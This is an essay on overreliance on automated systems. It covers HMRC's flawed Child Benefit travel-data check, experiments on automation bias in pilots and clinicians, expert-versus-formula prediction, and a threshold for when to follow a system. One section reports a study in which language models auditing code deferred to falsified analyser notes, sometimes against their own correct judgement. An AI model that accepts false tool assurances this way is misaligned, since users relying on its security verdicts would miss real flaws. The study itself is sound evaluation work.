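The longer window brought in claims for children born after their parents' absence. If a couple spent most of 2021 abroad, came home and had a baby in 2023, the travel record was accurate but irrelevant to the claim. HMRC already had the child's date of birth, so it didn't need better travel data to see this. A rule comparing the date of birth with the dates of travel would have removed the case, and HMRC later added one.

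Northern Ireland had the highest known error rate. Residents can fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across an open border, and the Home Office has no data on that return. In a September letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) reported that HMRC had opened enquiries on 826 claimants there and found 744 of them (90 per cent) eligible.

MPs had already asked how HMRC could have overlooked the border. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports the answer of Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the issue. This is hard to accept if the pilot's errors there resembled those of the rollout, because about 126 of the 140 claimants would then have been eligible, compared with about 55 at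 the pilot's overall rate. A sample of 140 is large enough to show that difference, but only if someone counts Northern Ireland separately.

### How many were eligible

The National Audit Office compared the outcomes of the pilot and the rollout as of April 2026. It counted everyone HMRC investigated, including those cleared by the payroll check, so that the different timing of the check would not distort the comparison.

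| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

So 14,156 of the claimants in the rollout, or 59 per cent, were eligible. A National Audit Office press summary reports that payments stopped without warning for over 8,000 eligible people. That number appears to leave out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, although their payments had stopped too.

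The late payroll check explains why those 5,327 people lost money for weeks. It can't explain the fall from 54 to 38 per cent, since both columns include the people it cleared. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, from late October. The auditors thought this had probably lowered the standard of proof. If so, some ineligible people may have kept their benefit, and the match was better than 38 per cent suggests. The five-year window would have made the match worse by adding people who really were eligible. The published figures do not separate the two effects.

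An early payroll check would not have spared most of the eligible claimants from having to prove their residence. It would have cleared at least the 5,327, and probably some others who proved their case before HMRC brought the check back. The Detail quotes HMRC as "unable to completely disaggregate" the two groups. But PAYE does not cover the self-employed or parents without a job. On these figures, up to 8,829 eligible people would still have had to provide proof.

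The figure of 9,010 ineligible claimants also has a weakness, because it appears to include people who never replied. Under HMRC's procedure, a claimant who did not answer within a month lost the benefit. The auditors do not say how many such people there were, but the monthly table in the letter from Marks suggests that the number is large. Between the end of December and the end of February, open enquiries fell from 10,000 to 500, while the number of people found ineligible rose from 1,000 to 9,600 and the number found eligible rose by only 900. Dunton reports that HMRC's chief executive told MPs in January about 5,600 open cases in which the claimants had not responded to letters or calls and HMRC deemed them to have left the country. If all of these claimants were later counted as ineligible, they would make up more than half of the ineligible total.

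A parent's failure to reply is some evidence that the family has left the UK, especially once payments have stopped, because an eligible parent then has a strong reason to call. But a parent may also not reply because they moved within the UK and never received the letter, or because they gave up on the 73 questions. Appeals give a rough idea of how often the decisions were wrong. Between February and July 2026 the number of claimants deemed ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300, mostly because HMRC reversed decisions on request. In the pilot, about 14 per cent of the findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, according to The Detail. Neither figure includes wrong decisions that people never learned of or did not contest.

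### Why the figure was once 71 per cent

In January 2026 HMRC's chief executive gave MPs a much higher figure, saying that 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants (71 per cent) had their payments back by the end of December and that HMRC had found just under 5 per cent to be non-compliant. He corrected this in March. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of his letter, HMRC had wrongly included people whose cases it had assessed at the outset but never opened, and who had therefore not lost any payments.

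The corrected number for the end of December is 12,800, or 54 per cent, after removing some 4,200 cases that did not belong in the count. Enquiries that closed later added about 1,600 eligible people, which raised the number to 14,400 by July, about 60 per cent. The fall from 71 to 60 per cent therefore does not mean that HMRC reinstated thousands of families and later found them ineligible. The number of ineligible people rose mainly because HMRC decided most of the ineligible cases in January and February.

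In its own statistics, HMRC had thus mistaken records of initial assessments for records of suspended claims, an error much like the one it made with the travel data. It also corrected its count of claimants in Northern Ireland from 346 to about 800. The inquiry page for the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), which invited evidence until July, still cited HMRC's January report of over 70 per cent after HMRC had corrected that figure.

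The chief executive presented the revision as good news because the exercise had found more fraud and error than the interim figures in January suggested. But an internal document obtained by The Detail had predicted that 64 per cent of the cases would prove ineligible, and about 40 per cent were.

### The case for the match

The National Audit Office called the idea of using travel data innovative and said that the experience should not deter HMRC from trying new methods. Meg Hillier, chair of the Treasury Committee, accused HMRC of being "cavalier with people's finances" but also said it was right to look for new ways to fight fraud.

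There are good reasons for their position. Before the match, HMRC mostly learned of a move abroad when the claimant had told another part of the department, so a parent who told nobody could draw the benefit for years. The alternative HMRC considered, asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, would burden 6.9 million families, while the first rollout reached about one in 290 of them. Despite the match's faults, more than a third of the people it flagged were, as far as HMRC could establish, not entitled to the money. In the pilot's sample as a whole, the match found that about one in 90 claimants were not entitled.

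HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims on which it based the estimate. At current rates a family of average size receives around £2,000 a year, so the estimate must count about three years of payments for each claim. This is plausible when a child is young and nobody would otherwise have noticed the move, but it is a forecast of what would have happened without the rollout. The estimate also depends on whether the people who never replied had really left. The £60 million is a gross figure. Staff handled over 22,500 calls, and HMRC has yet to revise the costs, which will include the work of correcting the process.

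The harm to families is harder to measure. Parents told reporters that they had suddenly lost income and had to send in bank statements and medical records. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, and it told the auditors that complaints and compensation had both remained low. Because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, the compensation total is a poor measure of how many people suffered either. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long, on average, eligible families had waited for their payments to resume.

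Much of this harm came from how HMRC used the flags. A match that is right four times in ten is useful for choosing which claimants to ask, but it does damage when HMRC stops a payment first and the claimant has to disprove the flag afterwards. The Home Office had warned about something close to this.

### The restart in 2026

HMRC resumed the exercise in March 2026, starting with 50 new enquiries a week. It now checks payroll records before it contacts anyone, and it has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the travel data. It excludes claims for children born after the absence and residents of Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends a payment, and another month before it decides. They need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and since April they have been able to send it online.

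Extra data sources and checks reduce the number of wrong flags, and the month's notice makes the rest less harmful. The notice may matter more, because it also protects the self-employed parent whom the payroll check can't clear. It does little for someone who never receives the letters.

By 27 July, Marks reported, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, of which almost half had ended in a finding of ineligibility. He compared this with 39 per cent in the first rollout. The comparison makes the new process look better than it is, because the older figure includes the people whom the payroll check now removes in advance. Without those 5,327 people, about half of the decided cases in the first rollout were ineligible too. The new rate may still rise, because in the first rollout the people who replied got their decisions early and were mostly eligible, while decisions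 on the others came later. Many employed parents no longer get a letter at all, which is a clear improvement.

HMRC now runs the exercise routinely. Marks expects it to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government had forecast, and HMRC is working with the Home Office to make up some of the difference. One proposal is to check for absences over a longer period, which previously happened by accident. HMRC plans to exclude absences that ended before the family's claim began, and to avoid investigating the same person twice for the same risk. These safeguards would address the case of the child born after the parents came home. But even a real absence four years ago is weak evidence of where a family lives now, although it may prove a past overpayment.

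## How people come to rely too much on a system

A doctor or caseworker who receives a wrong output can still catch the error before acting on it. But in experiments since the 1990s, many people have missed such errors, even when researchers had warned them that the system made mistakes and given them access to the correct information. A person's final approval therefore gives less protection than it appears to.

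### Two errors on one prescription

Suppose a doctor uses a hospital program that checks doses against a child's recorded weight. Her patient weighs 14 kilograms, so at 10 milligrams per kilogram the limit should be 140 milligrams. She enters 400 milligrams by mistake, and no warning appears because the child's weight is missing from the file. If she assumes the dose is safe because there was no warning, she makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

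Now suppose she enters a correct dose of 130 milligrams, but a nurse has wrongly recorded the child's weight as 4 kilograms. The program warns that the dose is more than three times the limit, and she cancels a drug that the child needs. Acting on this wrong advice is a commission error. Automation bias can cause both errors, since in both she relies on the screen instead of checking the child and the file.

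Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. A doctor who no longer checks whether patients' files include a weight is complacent, even if every weight is there and she makes no mistake. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, regard following a program's advice without checking it as much the same fault. They distinguish this from a decision bias in the strict sense, in which a user checks, finds that the sources disagree, and follows the program anyway.

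A single error doesn't prove automation bias, because the doctor might have overlooked the 400 milligrams even without the program. To measure how much the program contributes to such errors, researchers have to give the same cases to people who work without it.

### Missed signals in a flight simulator

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people working with and without a computer aid. The participants, 80 undergraduates, did a simplified version of a pilot's job on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced the map and gauge events and recommended a response. The other half had only the map and gauges.

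Each student went through 100 events in eight sessions of a little over eight minutes each. The aid was right about 88 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six. Students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate. They still missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

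Even so, the aid raised the total score from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. Its users gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If the gain and loss per event stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important, which would be a poor assumption in a real cockpit. Users would also probably trust an aid less if it failed that often.

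Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 student volunteers, none of them pilots, who took part for course credit and had only two five-minute practice runs. Their error rates are therefore no guide to those of an airline crew, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Aids that identified the type of icing helped the pilots when correct. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than without any, mostly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

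### Nine patients and a faulty alert

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the prescribing example, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient had a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, one of which would be dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three.

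For each student, the alerts were switched off in three cases, correct in three, and wrong in three. When they were wrong, the program failed to flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference from within the program and had instructions to check the alerts against it and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

| Alerts | Cases where the student missed the dangerous medicine | Cases where the student left out the safe medicine |
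|---|---|---|
| Off | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. Wrong alerts raised the share of dangerous prescriptions that students missed by 29 percentage points, a relative increase of almost 60 per cent compared with no alerts. Wrong alerts also made students about nine times as likely to leave out the safe medicine.

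The 78 per cent figure may overstate the effect of a missing alert alone. Every case with a missing alert also had a false one, and a student who had just dealt with the false alert may have felt that the patient's only problem was solved. In a real hospital, a program can miss a danger without showing any alert.

The students also sometimes ignored correct alerts, for instance because the patient already took the medicine regularly. They had trouble spotting the program's errors, and some also had trouble telling when it was right.

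Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the log of when these students had opened the drug reference, leaving out cases in which the program had interrupted them with another task. Eleven of the 120 students never opened the reference. In cases where students did open it, they spent 34 per cent of their time in it when the alerts were off, 27 per cent when the alerts were wrong and 18 per cent when they were correct. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the program failed to flag it than when the alerts were off.

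Since every student worked both with and without alerts, in random order, the alerts very probably caused the drop in checking. Whether less checking led to more errors is less certain. Students who looked up the relevant medicine made fewer errors, but they may also have been more careful or better informed in general. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think the link is very likely causal, which is plausible because the reference contained the answer.

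Of the students who opened the reference page that contradicted a false alert, 46 per cent still left out the safe medicine. Those who avoided this error spent about 30 per cent of their time in the reference, compared with 24 per cent for those who made it. Click counts can therefore overstate how carefully users check a source.

### From students to working clinicians

Most of these medical students had little experience of electronic prescribing, and their mistakes could not harm a patient. Experienced doctors know more about the drugs, so they might catch more errors. But they also work under time pressure and may have used a mostly reliable program for years, both of which could make them check less. Error rates among hospital doctors could therefore be higher or lower than the students' rates, but other studies show that professionals have the same problem.

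*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews the research across several fields. In the thesis version, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), the search returned 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria, including 30 from healthcare and 26 from aviation. Most of the studies found that decision support improved performance overall.

The review's most quoted result, that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent, comes from four of the 74 studies. Three compared how people interpreted electrocardiograms with and without a wrong computer reading, and the fourth tested whether nurses could find errors in orders for drug infusions. Participants made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54 per cent) with the wrong advice and in 172 of 407 (42 per cent) without it. The 26 per cent is a relative increase, from about 42 wrong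 decisions in 100 cases to about 53. The confidence interval runs from 11 to 44 per cent, and two of the four studies did not establish an effect on their own.

The increase applies only to cases in which the system is wrong. If a system gives wrong advice in 5 per cent of cases, and that advice leads to 12 extra wrong decisions per 100 of those cases, it adds 6 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases. Whether the system is worth having depends on how many errors it prevents in the other 950.

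Some studies record clinicians' answers before and after they see the system's advice. When a clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one, researchers call it a negative consultation. Goddard considers this the clearest measure of automation bias because it excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. In four studies, negative consultations occurred in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, and an average improvement can hide them. In the study with the lowest rate, clinicians changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 12 per cent of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 6 per cent. In another, correct answers rose from 29 to 50 per cent, although 7 per cent of cases went from right to wrong.

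These four studies had no control group to show how many people change a right answer on second thoughts without any advice. A more recent study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), didn't have one either. In it, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from artificial intelligence (AI) software. The software improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of the consultations an expert abandoned a right answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the software.

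Rosbach and colleagues also examined how far the experts moved towards the software's estimate. A standard measure is the weight of advice, where $I$ is the first estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

An expert who starts at 40 per cent, sees the software's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical model, the software's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's first one. This need not be a mistake, since the average of two independent estimates of similar quality is usually better than either. It becomes overreliance if experts give the software the same weight on images where it is clearly wrong.

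A study of mammogram reading by Dratsch and colleagues, which the narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose which 12 of the 40 would be wrong, so the results show how radiologists respond to an error but not how often they meet one.

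The pathology figure is the rate at which experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the advice of working software, while the mammogram figures cover only cases in which researchers had planted a wrong suggestion. The range from 7 per cent to more than half therefore does not show that pathologists are more careful than radiologists.

### Why people stop checking

Saving effort is the proposed cause with the most direct evidence. People tend to prefer quick, adequate thinking to slow, accurate thinking, and an alert offers a quick way to decide. The drop in the time students spent in the drug reference fits this, as do two experiments by Bahner and colleagues, summarised by Manzey and colleagues. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants accepted it in one experiment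 and 75 per cent in the other. Most of those who accepted it had not made the necessary checks, and only a minority of the participants who had made every check accepted it.

Skitka's results complicate this explanation. Students with the aid found the job as hard as those without it and reported as much effort. They were also no better with the joystick, so if the aid saved them any attention, they did not visibly use it. People can also make less effort without logs showing it. Manzey and colleagues found that some people looked at the contradictory information but did not take it in, which they call "looking-but-not-seeing". Others seemed to notice the contradiction and discount it. More time to check would help people who skip the source, but it may do little for those who already open it.

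Heavy workload is a common explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Many researchers have held that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. In the prescribing experiment, however, neither longer medicine lists nor interruptions made students more likely to follow wrong alerts. Lyell and colleagues caution that the longer lists may not have been hard enough, because students without alerts missed about half of the dangerous medicines whether the list was short or long. A separate analysis of the same students found that those who missed the dangerous medicine had a lower mental load than those who caught it. The workload explanation predicts the opposite, but the finding fits well with the idea that people rely on alerts to save effort.

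Among the pathologists, time pressure did not raise the number of negative consultations, but it made the experts rely more on the software and end up further from the true value when the software misled them. A heavy workload may therefore worsen the consequences of overreliance without making it more frequent. The study covered only 28 experts and one task, so this result is preliminary.

Another proposed cause is the computer's authority, since people may defer to it because they think it more objective than a person. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that tested this. Participants received a numeric prediction about each of three teachers, either from an algorithm or from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any experiment, and the civil servants in the third were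 less likely to. Goddard's review includes an experiment with the opposite result, in which people were inclined to trust an automated aid over a human one.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's results are evidence against the idea that people defer more to computers than to other people, but not against overreliance in general. If a caseworker accepts a wrong fraud flag as readily as a wrong remark from a senior colleague, the claimant loses the benefit either way. The wrong flag may also do more damage, because one rule can send the same error to every caseworker in the country.

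The form of the advice may matter more than its source. In the icing experiment, wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do than when it only identified the type of icing. But when Manzey and colleagues tested three aids on 56 engineering students, automation bias appeared whether the aid only diagnosed a fault or also carried out the repair. Removing the recommendation therefore doesn't guarantee that users will check the diagnosis.

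Early experience of a reliable system is a better-supported cause of overreliance. In the life-support experiments, participants who had never seen the aid fail in training checked it less. Manzey and colleagues later found that seeing a failure changes people's behaviour more than seeing the aid work well. In the mammogram study, radiologists received ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, to establish the product's credibility. Because all the radiologists received them, the study can't show how much of the effect came from those early suggestions.

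Good systems give most new users just such a start. If a program is wrong in one case in 200 and a doctor uses it for 20 cases a week, the chance that she meets no error in her first four weeks is

$$.995^{80} \approx .67$$

or about two in three. It is higher still that she notices none, because she has to recognise an error to learn from it. By the time one matters, she may have months of evidence that checking is a waste of time.

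Experience with a task tends to reduce people's reliance on a decision-support system, while experience with the system tends to increase it. According to Goddard, physicians with more clinical experience are less likely to accept bad advice, although the studies do not all agree. In one experiment, familiarity with an aid made people monitor it less. Self-confidence also tends to protect people from overreliance, and trust in the system tends to make them rely on it more. Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that experts who were confident working alone relied less on the software, while those who were confident using it relied on it more.

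Making a program more accurate has a limited benefit because, as Lyell and colleagues point out, users of highly accurate automation are worse at detecting the errors that remain. A more accurate program can still be an improvement. If it makes half as many errors as the old one, more errors get through only if users miss more than twice as large a share of them. This is impossible for someone who missed 60 per cent of the old program's errors. But if someone who missed 20 per cent stops checking altogether, two and a half times as many errors get through as before.

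### Neglect of data quality

In all of these experiments, people who doubted the program could turn to another source. But when the data are wrong, checking the program may not help. If the child's file gives 41 kilograms instead of 14, a doctor who distrusts the program and works out the limit by hand will get the same wrong answer. She shows no automation bias, since she did the reasoning herself, but she has neglected the quality of the data. To find the error, she would have to doubt the record and weigh the child.

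The two faults can also occur together. A caseworker may accept a refusal of the heating supplement both because she trusts the program to apply the rules and because she has never considered that the register could be out of date. If someone teaches her to recalculate every result, she will catch programming errors but still refuse claimants who appear ineligible only because their register entries are out of date.

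An obvious remedy is to show users how reliable each piece of data is, for instance by putting a date or an error rate beside it. Such a label works only if it changes decisions. Suppose a caseworker has two claims from people with the same income, and the register shows two adults at both addresses. One entry is marked as confirmed last month, and the other is nine years old. If she immediately refuses both claims, she has not used the dates, even if she remembers them. To test a label, researchers therefore have to compare decisions made with and without it, not just ask people whether they noticed it.

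Skitka's students had information of this kind, though about their instruments rather than records. Afterwards, all 40 students with the aid remembered that the gauges and map were accurate, and 37 remembered that the aid was not fully reliable. On average they estimated its reliability at about 81 or 82 per cent, below the actual 94 per cent. They gave these estimates at the end, so they may have rated the aid more highly at the start. Even so, overestimating the aid does not easily explain their errors. They knew the gauges and map were more reliable, but still followed the aid most of the time when it gave a wrong instruction.

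A label on data may be harder to use, because a caseworker would have to reconsider the reliability of the data for every claim, while the students needed to remember one fact that held throughout the experiment. An organization can also fail to act on a warning about its data, as HMRC did with the Home Office's advice on the travel records.

### Language models as users

Software developers now often give language models the output of other programs as evidence, so the model is in the same position as a doctor reading an alert. In the preprint *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models handle such evidence when it is false. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions (short pieces of program code), each made up of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. An analyser, a program that examines code without running it, produced notes on which safety checks each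 function contained. A language model then had to decide whether the function was safe.

A typical flaw of this kind is code that copies text into a fixed-size space in memory without first checking the text's length. Liu and Gao falsified some of the notes, writing either that the missing check was present (a false assurance) or that the check in the repaired version was missing (a false alarm). The model had the code, so it could have compared either note with it. Liu and Gao used true notes about the same operations as the comparison, so that any difference came from the falsehood rather than from the presence of a note.

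The study covered eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits. A full set of true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models' answers contradicted them far more often than false assurances. Liu and Gao argue that a false alarm prompts a search for the supposedly missing check, and the search finds that check, while an assurance prompts no search.

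The cause is unlikely to be an inability to follow the code. In a preliminary test on Python programs, one of the models made 337 verifiable statements about program structure, all of them correct. In several audits of C and C++ code, the same model reached a correct judgement but then deferred to a note instead.

Accepting a false assurance resembles an omission error, since in both cases the user misses a problem because the tool indicated that all was well. Accepting a false alarm resembles a commission error. Among the medical students, false and missing alerts had nearly equal effects as shares of their possible maximums, although the raw figures seem to show the opposite pattern. False alerts changed the students' decisions by 57 points and missing alerts by 29. But the students already missed 49 per cent of the dangerous medicines without any alerts, so missing alerts could add at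 most 51 points, whereas false alerts could add 93. The effects were therefore 61 per cent of the maximum for false alerts and 56 per cent for missing ones.

Liu and Gao had a similar problem, because a false alarm can hardly affect a model that already flags almost every function. So they measured how far each false note moved the verdicts towards its claim, and repeated the test on seven new models with hypotheses fixed in advance. False assurances again had a stronger effect than false alarms, with a mean difference of .16 (95 per cent confidence interval .10 to .24). The new measure only partly solves the problem, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

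People and models may differ here because they faced different tasks. A student who obeys a false alert leaves out one medicine, which can feel like the cautious choice, and has to open a reference to discover the error, whereas the models had the code in the same prompt as the note. Students also saw nothing when an alert was missing, while the models were explicitly told that a check existed.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. Prompting people to verify has had little success either. Liu and Gao then moved the checking into a separate step. A model first compared each note with the code, and the auditing model then received the notes and was told which ones the code contradicted. In a test on 300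 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been chance.

The separate step works only because a false note can be checked against the code. If a caseworker, or a model in her place, compares a wrong register entry with a file copied from the same register, the two will agree and the check won't reveal the error.

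## When following the system is the better choice

Overruling a correct output is also an error. Researchers have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well, so anyone who rejects a formula's answer needs a good reason.

### Formulas against expert judgement

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported a way to predict which prisoners in Illinois would break parole. He gave each man one point for every favourable factor out of 21, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

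Burgess also compared his score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men with at least ten points, 86 per cent kept their parole, compared with 85 and 80 per cent of the men the psychiatrists considered safe. Of the men with fewer points, 51 per cent broke parole, compared with 30 and 51 per cent of the men the psychiatrists considered likely to break it. The score was hardly more accurate than the better psychiatrist on each count. But it produced a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists called some cases uncertain, and a clerk could calculate the score in a minute.

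The psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons of experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He considered only problems with a few possible outcomes, where the expert and the formula have the same data, and concluded that the formula does as well or better. He thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

Later reviews support him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 comparisons from studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, meaning any fixed procedure that a computer could carry out, was about 10 per cent more accurate on average than the experts. It was substantially better in 63 comparisons and about equal in 65, and the experts were substantially better in eight. Training and experience did not help the experts close the gap, and interviewing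 the person concerned widened it. The only consistent feature of the eight exceptions was that the experts had more data than the formula. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, statistical methods did better in 52 per cent, the experts did better in 10 per cent, and the two were about equal in 38 per cent.

Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from scoring predictions by their average. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will keep their parole. Nobody who works only from the records can tell these men apart, so the best policy is to predict success for all of them, which is right 70 times. An expert who tries to pick out the 30 failures, but has no real way to recognise them, will be right about 58 times (.7 × .7 + .3 × .3 = .58). The same holds for forecasts stated as a probability $p$. A common measure, the Brier score, takes the squared difference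 between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The average penalty for these men is

$$.7(1-p)^2 + .3p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p = .7$, the rate of success in the group. If future cases resemble past ones, an expert can beat that rate only with information that the records lack.

Recht objects that the people affected care less about the average than about what happens to them. This is a good reason to let them contest a decision, but not to prefer the expert, whose judgement also goes wrong for some of them. A more serious limit for rule-based systems is that the comparisons test how well experts and formulas combine data, not how well they handle false records. Most of the formulas were also derived from past outcomes, while a benefit rule comes from a statute, and its author may never have checked it against outcomes.

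### Written rules in prescribing

The evidence on drug prescribing is more relevant here, because people write most of the rules that produce the warnings. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, drew mainly on 27 earlier reviews. It found moderately strong evidence that decision support reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it reduces injuries from drugs.

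The size of the benefit is uncertain. One pooled analysis of 11 studies found 76 per cent fewer medication errors with electronic prescribing, but none of the studies was randomised. Another analysis, limited to stronger study designs, pooled only two studies and found that the odds of an error were 26 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 69 per cent lower to 79 per cent higher. Many studies also compared software with paper, so part of the gain may come from legible typed orders. A study in an emergency department came closer to isolating the effect of the rules. Injuries from drugs fell from 7.1 to 3.4 per cent when the decision support was switched on. Correct alerts also prevented many errors in the experiment with medical students, and a doctor who ignores all alerts loses this protection.

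### The broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, the formula lacks a relevant fact. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, so the formula predicts that he will go tonight. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this should put the chance near zero.

The broken leg justifies an override because it is easy to verify, missing from the formula's data, and almost conclusive by itself. Most facts that seem to make a case special are much weaker evidence. The professor goes out on nine Fridays out of ten, so a fact makes staying at home the better guess only if it is more than nine times as common on the Fridays he stays at home as on the Fridays he goes out.

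Suppose a colleague predicts what the professor will do on 100 Fridays, and he stays at home on ten of them. The formula is right 90 times. If the colleague overrides it only on the four Fridays when he is in plaster, she is right 94 times. If she also overrides it on 16 Fridays when he looks tired, and he stays at home on three of those, she gains three correct predictions, loses 13 and ends up with 84. She does worse than the formula even though tiredness is about twice as common on the Fridays he stays at home as on the others.

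People who are free to override a formula tend to do it too often, partly because a true and vivid fact can feel decisive when it is not. They may also count a fact twice, as when a parole officer marks a man down for never having held a job even though Burgess's score has already deducted a point for that. And they seldom learn of their mistakes, because if the officer keeps a man in prison despite a score that favors release, nobody finds out whether he would have complied with parole.

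Meehl proposed testing an expert's claim that a case is different by counting how often the expert has been right when saying so. If the formula has a better record in those cases, the expert should follow it. The test is fair, but it needs a record of past overrides and their outcomes, and it doesn't work for a circumstance that nobody has seen before. Some circumstances clearly matter even without such a record, such as a broken leg when the formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema.

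### A standard for reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when, given what one knows of this case, it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement, after weighing the costs of the two possible errors. Let $p$ be the probability that the output is right, $F$ the cost of following a wrong output and $D$ the cost of departing from a right one. Following is better when $(1-p)F$ is less than $pD$, which is the same as

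$$p > \frac{F}{F+D}.$$

If following a wrong output is as bad as departing from a right one, following the system is the better choice when its output is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If following a wrong output is four times as bad, the output must be more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

Suppose the system refuses a claimant the heating supplement because the population register shows a second adult at the address. After a phone call, the caseworker concludes that the claimant lives alone. Suppose also that half of all claimants live alone and that, whether they do or not, the register is correct for about 95 per cent of them and the caseworker for about 85 per cent, with independent errors. The register is right and the caseworker wrong in 14.25 per cent of cases (.95 × .15), and the reverse is true in 4.25 per cent (.05 × .85). When they disagree, the register is therefore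 right 77 per cent of the time. If wrongly refusing the supplement is as harmful as wrongly granting it, the caseworker should accept the refusal.

Then she notices that the entry is nine years old. Suppose one entry in ten is that old, and only 60 per cent of the old entries are still right. Since 95 per cent of all entries are right, about 99 per cent of the newer ones must be. When she and the register disagree, the same calculation gives a 21 per cent chance that the register is right if the entry is old, and a 94 per cent chance if it is newer. This entry is old, so she should now trust her own conclusion.

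Out of 1,000 claims, a caseworker who always follows the register gets 950 right, one who always follows her own judgement gets 850 right, and one who follows the register except when the entry is old gets 975 right. The third does best even though the rule and the register's overall accuracy are the same for all three. Like the broken leg, an old entry is a reason to depart from the rule, but it is a fact about the record rather than the claimant.

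The better choice can also depend on how harmful each kind of error is. If wrongly refusing the supplement is four times as bad as wrongly paying it, a 77 per cent chance that the refusal is right is not enough to justify refusing. A caseworker who cannot see the dates of the entries should then award the supplement whenever she disagrees with the register, while one who can see them should still accept refusals based on newer entries. Either could also ask for a copy of the lease, which is often better than choosing between two uncertain sources.

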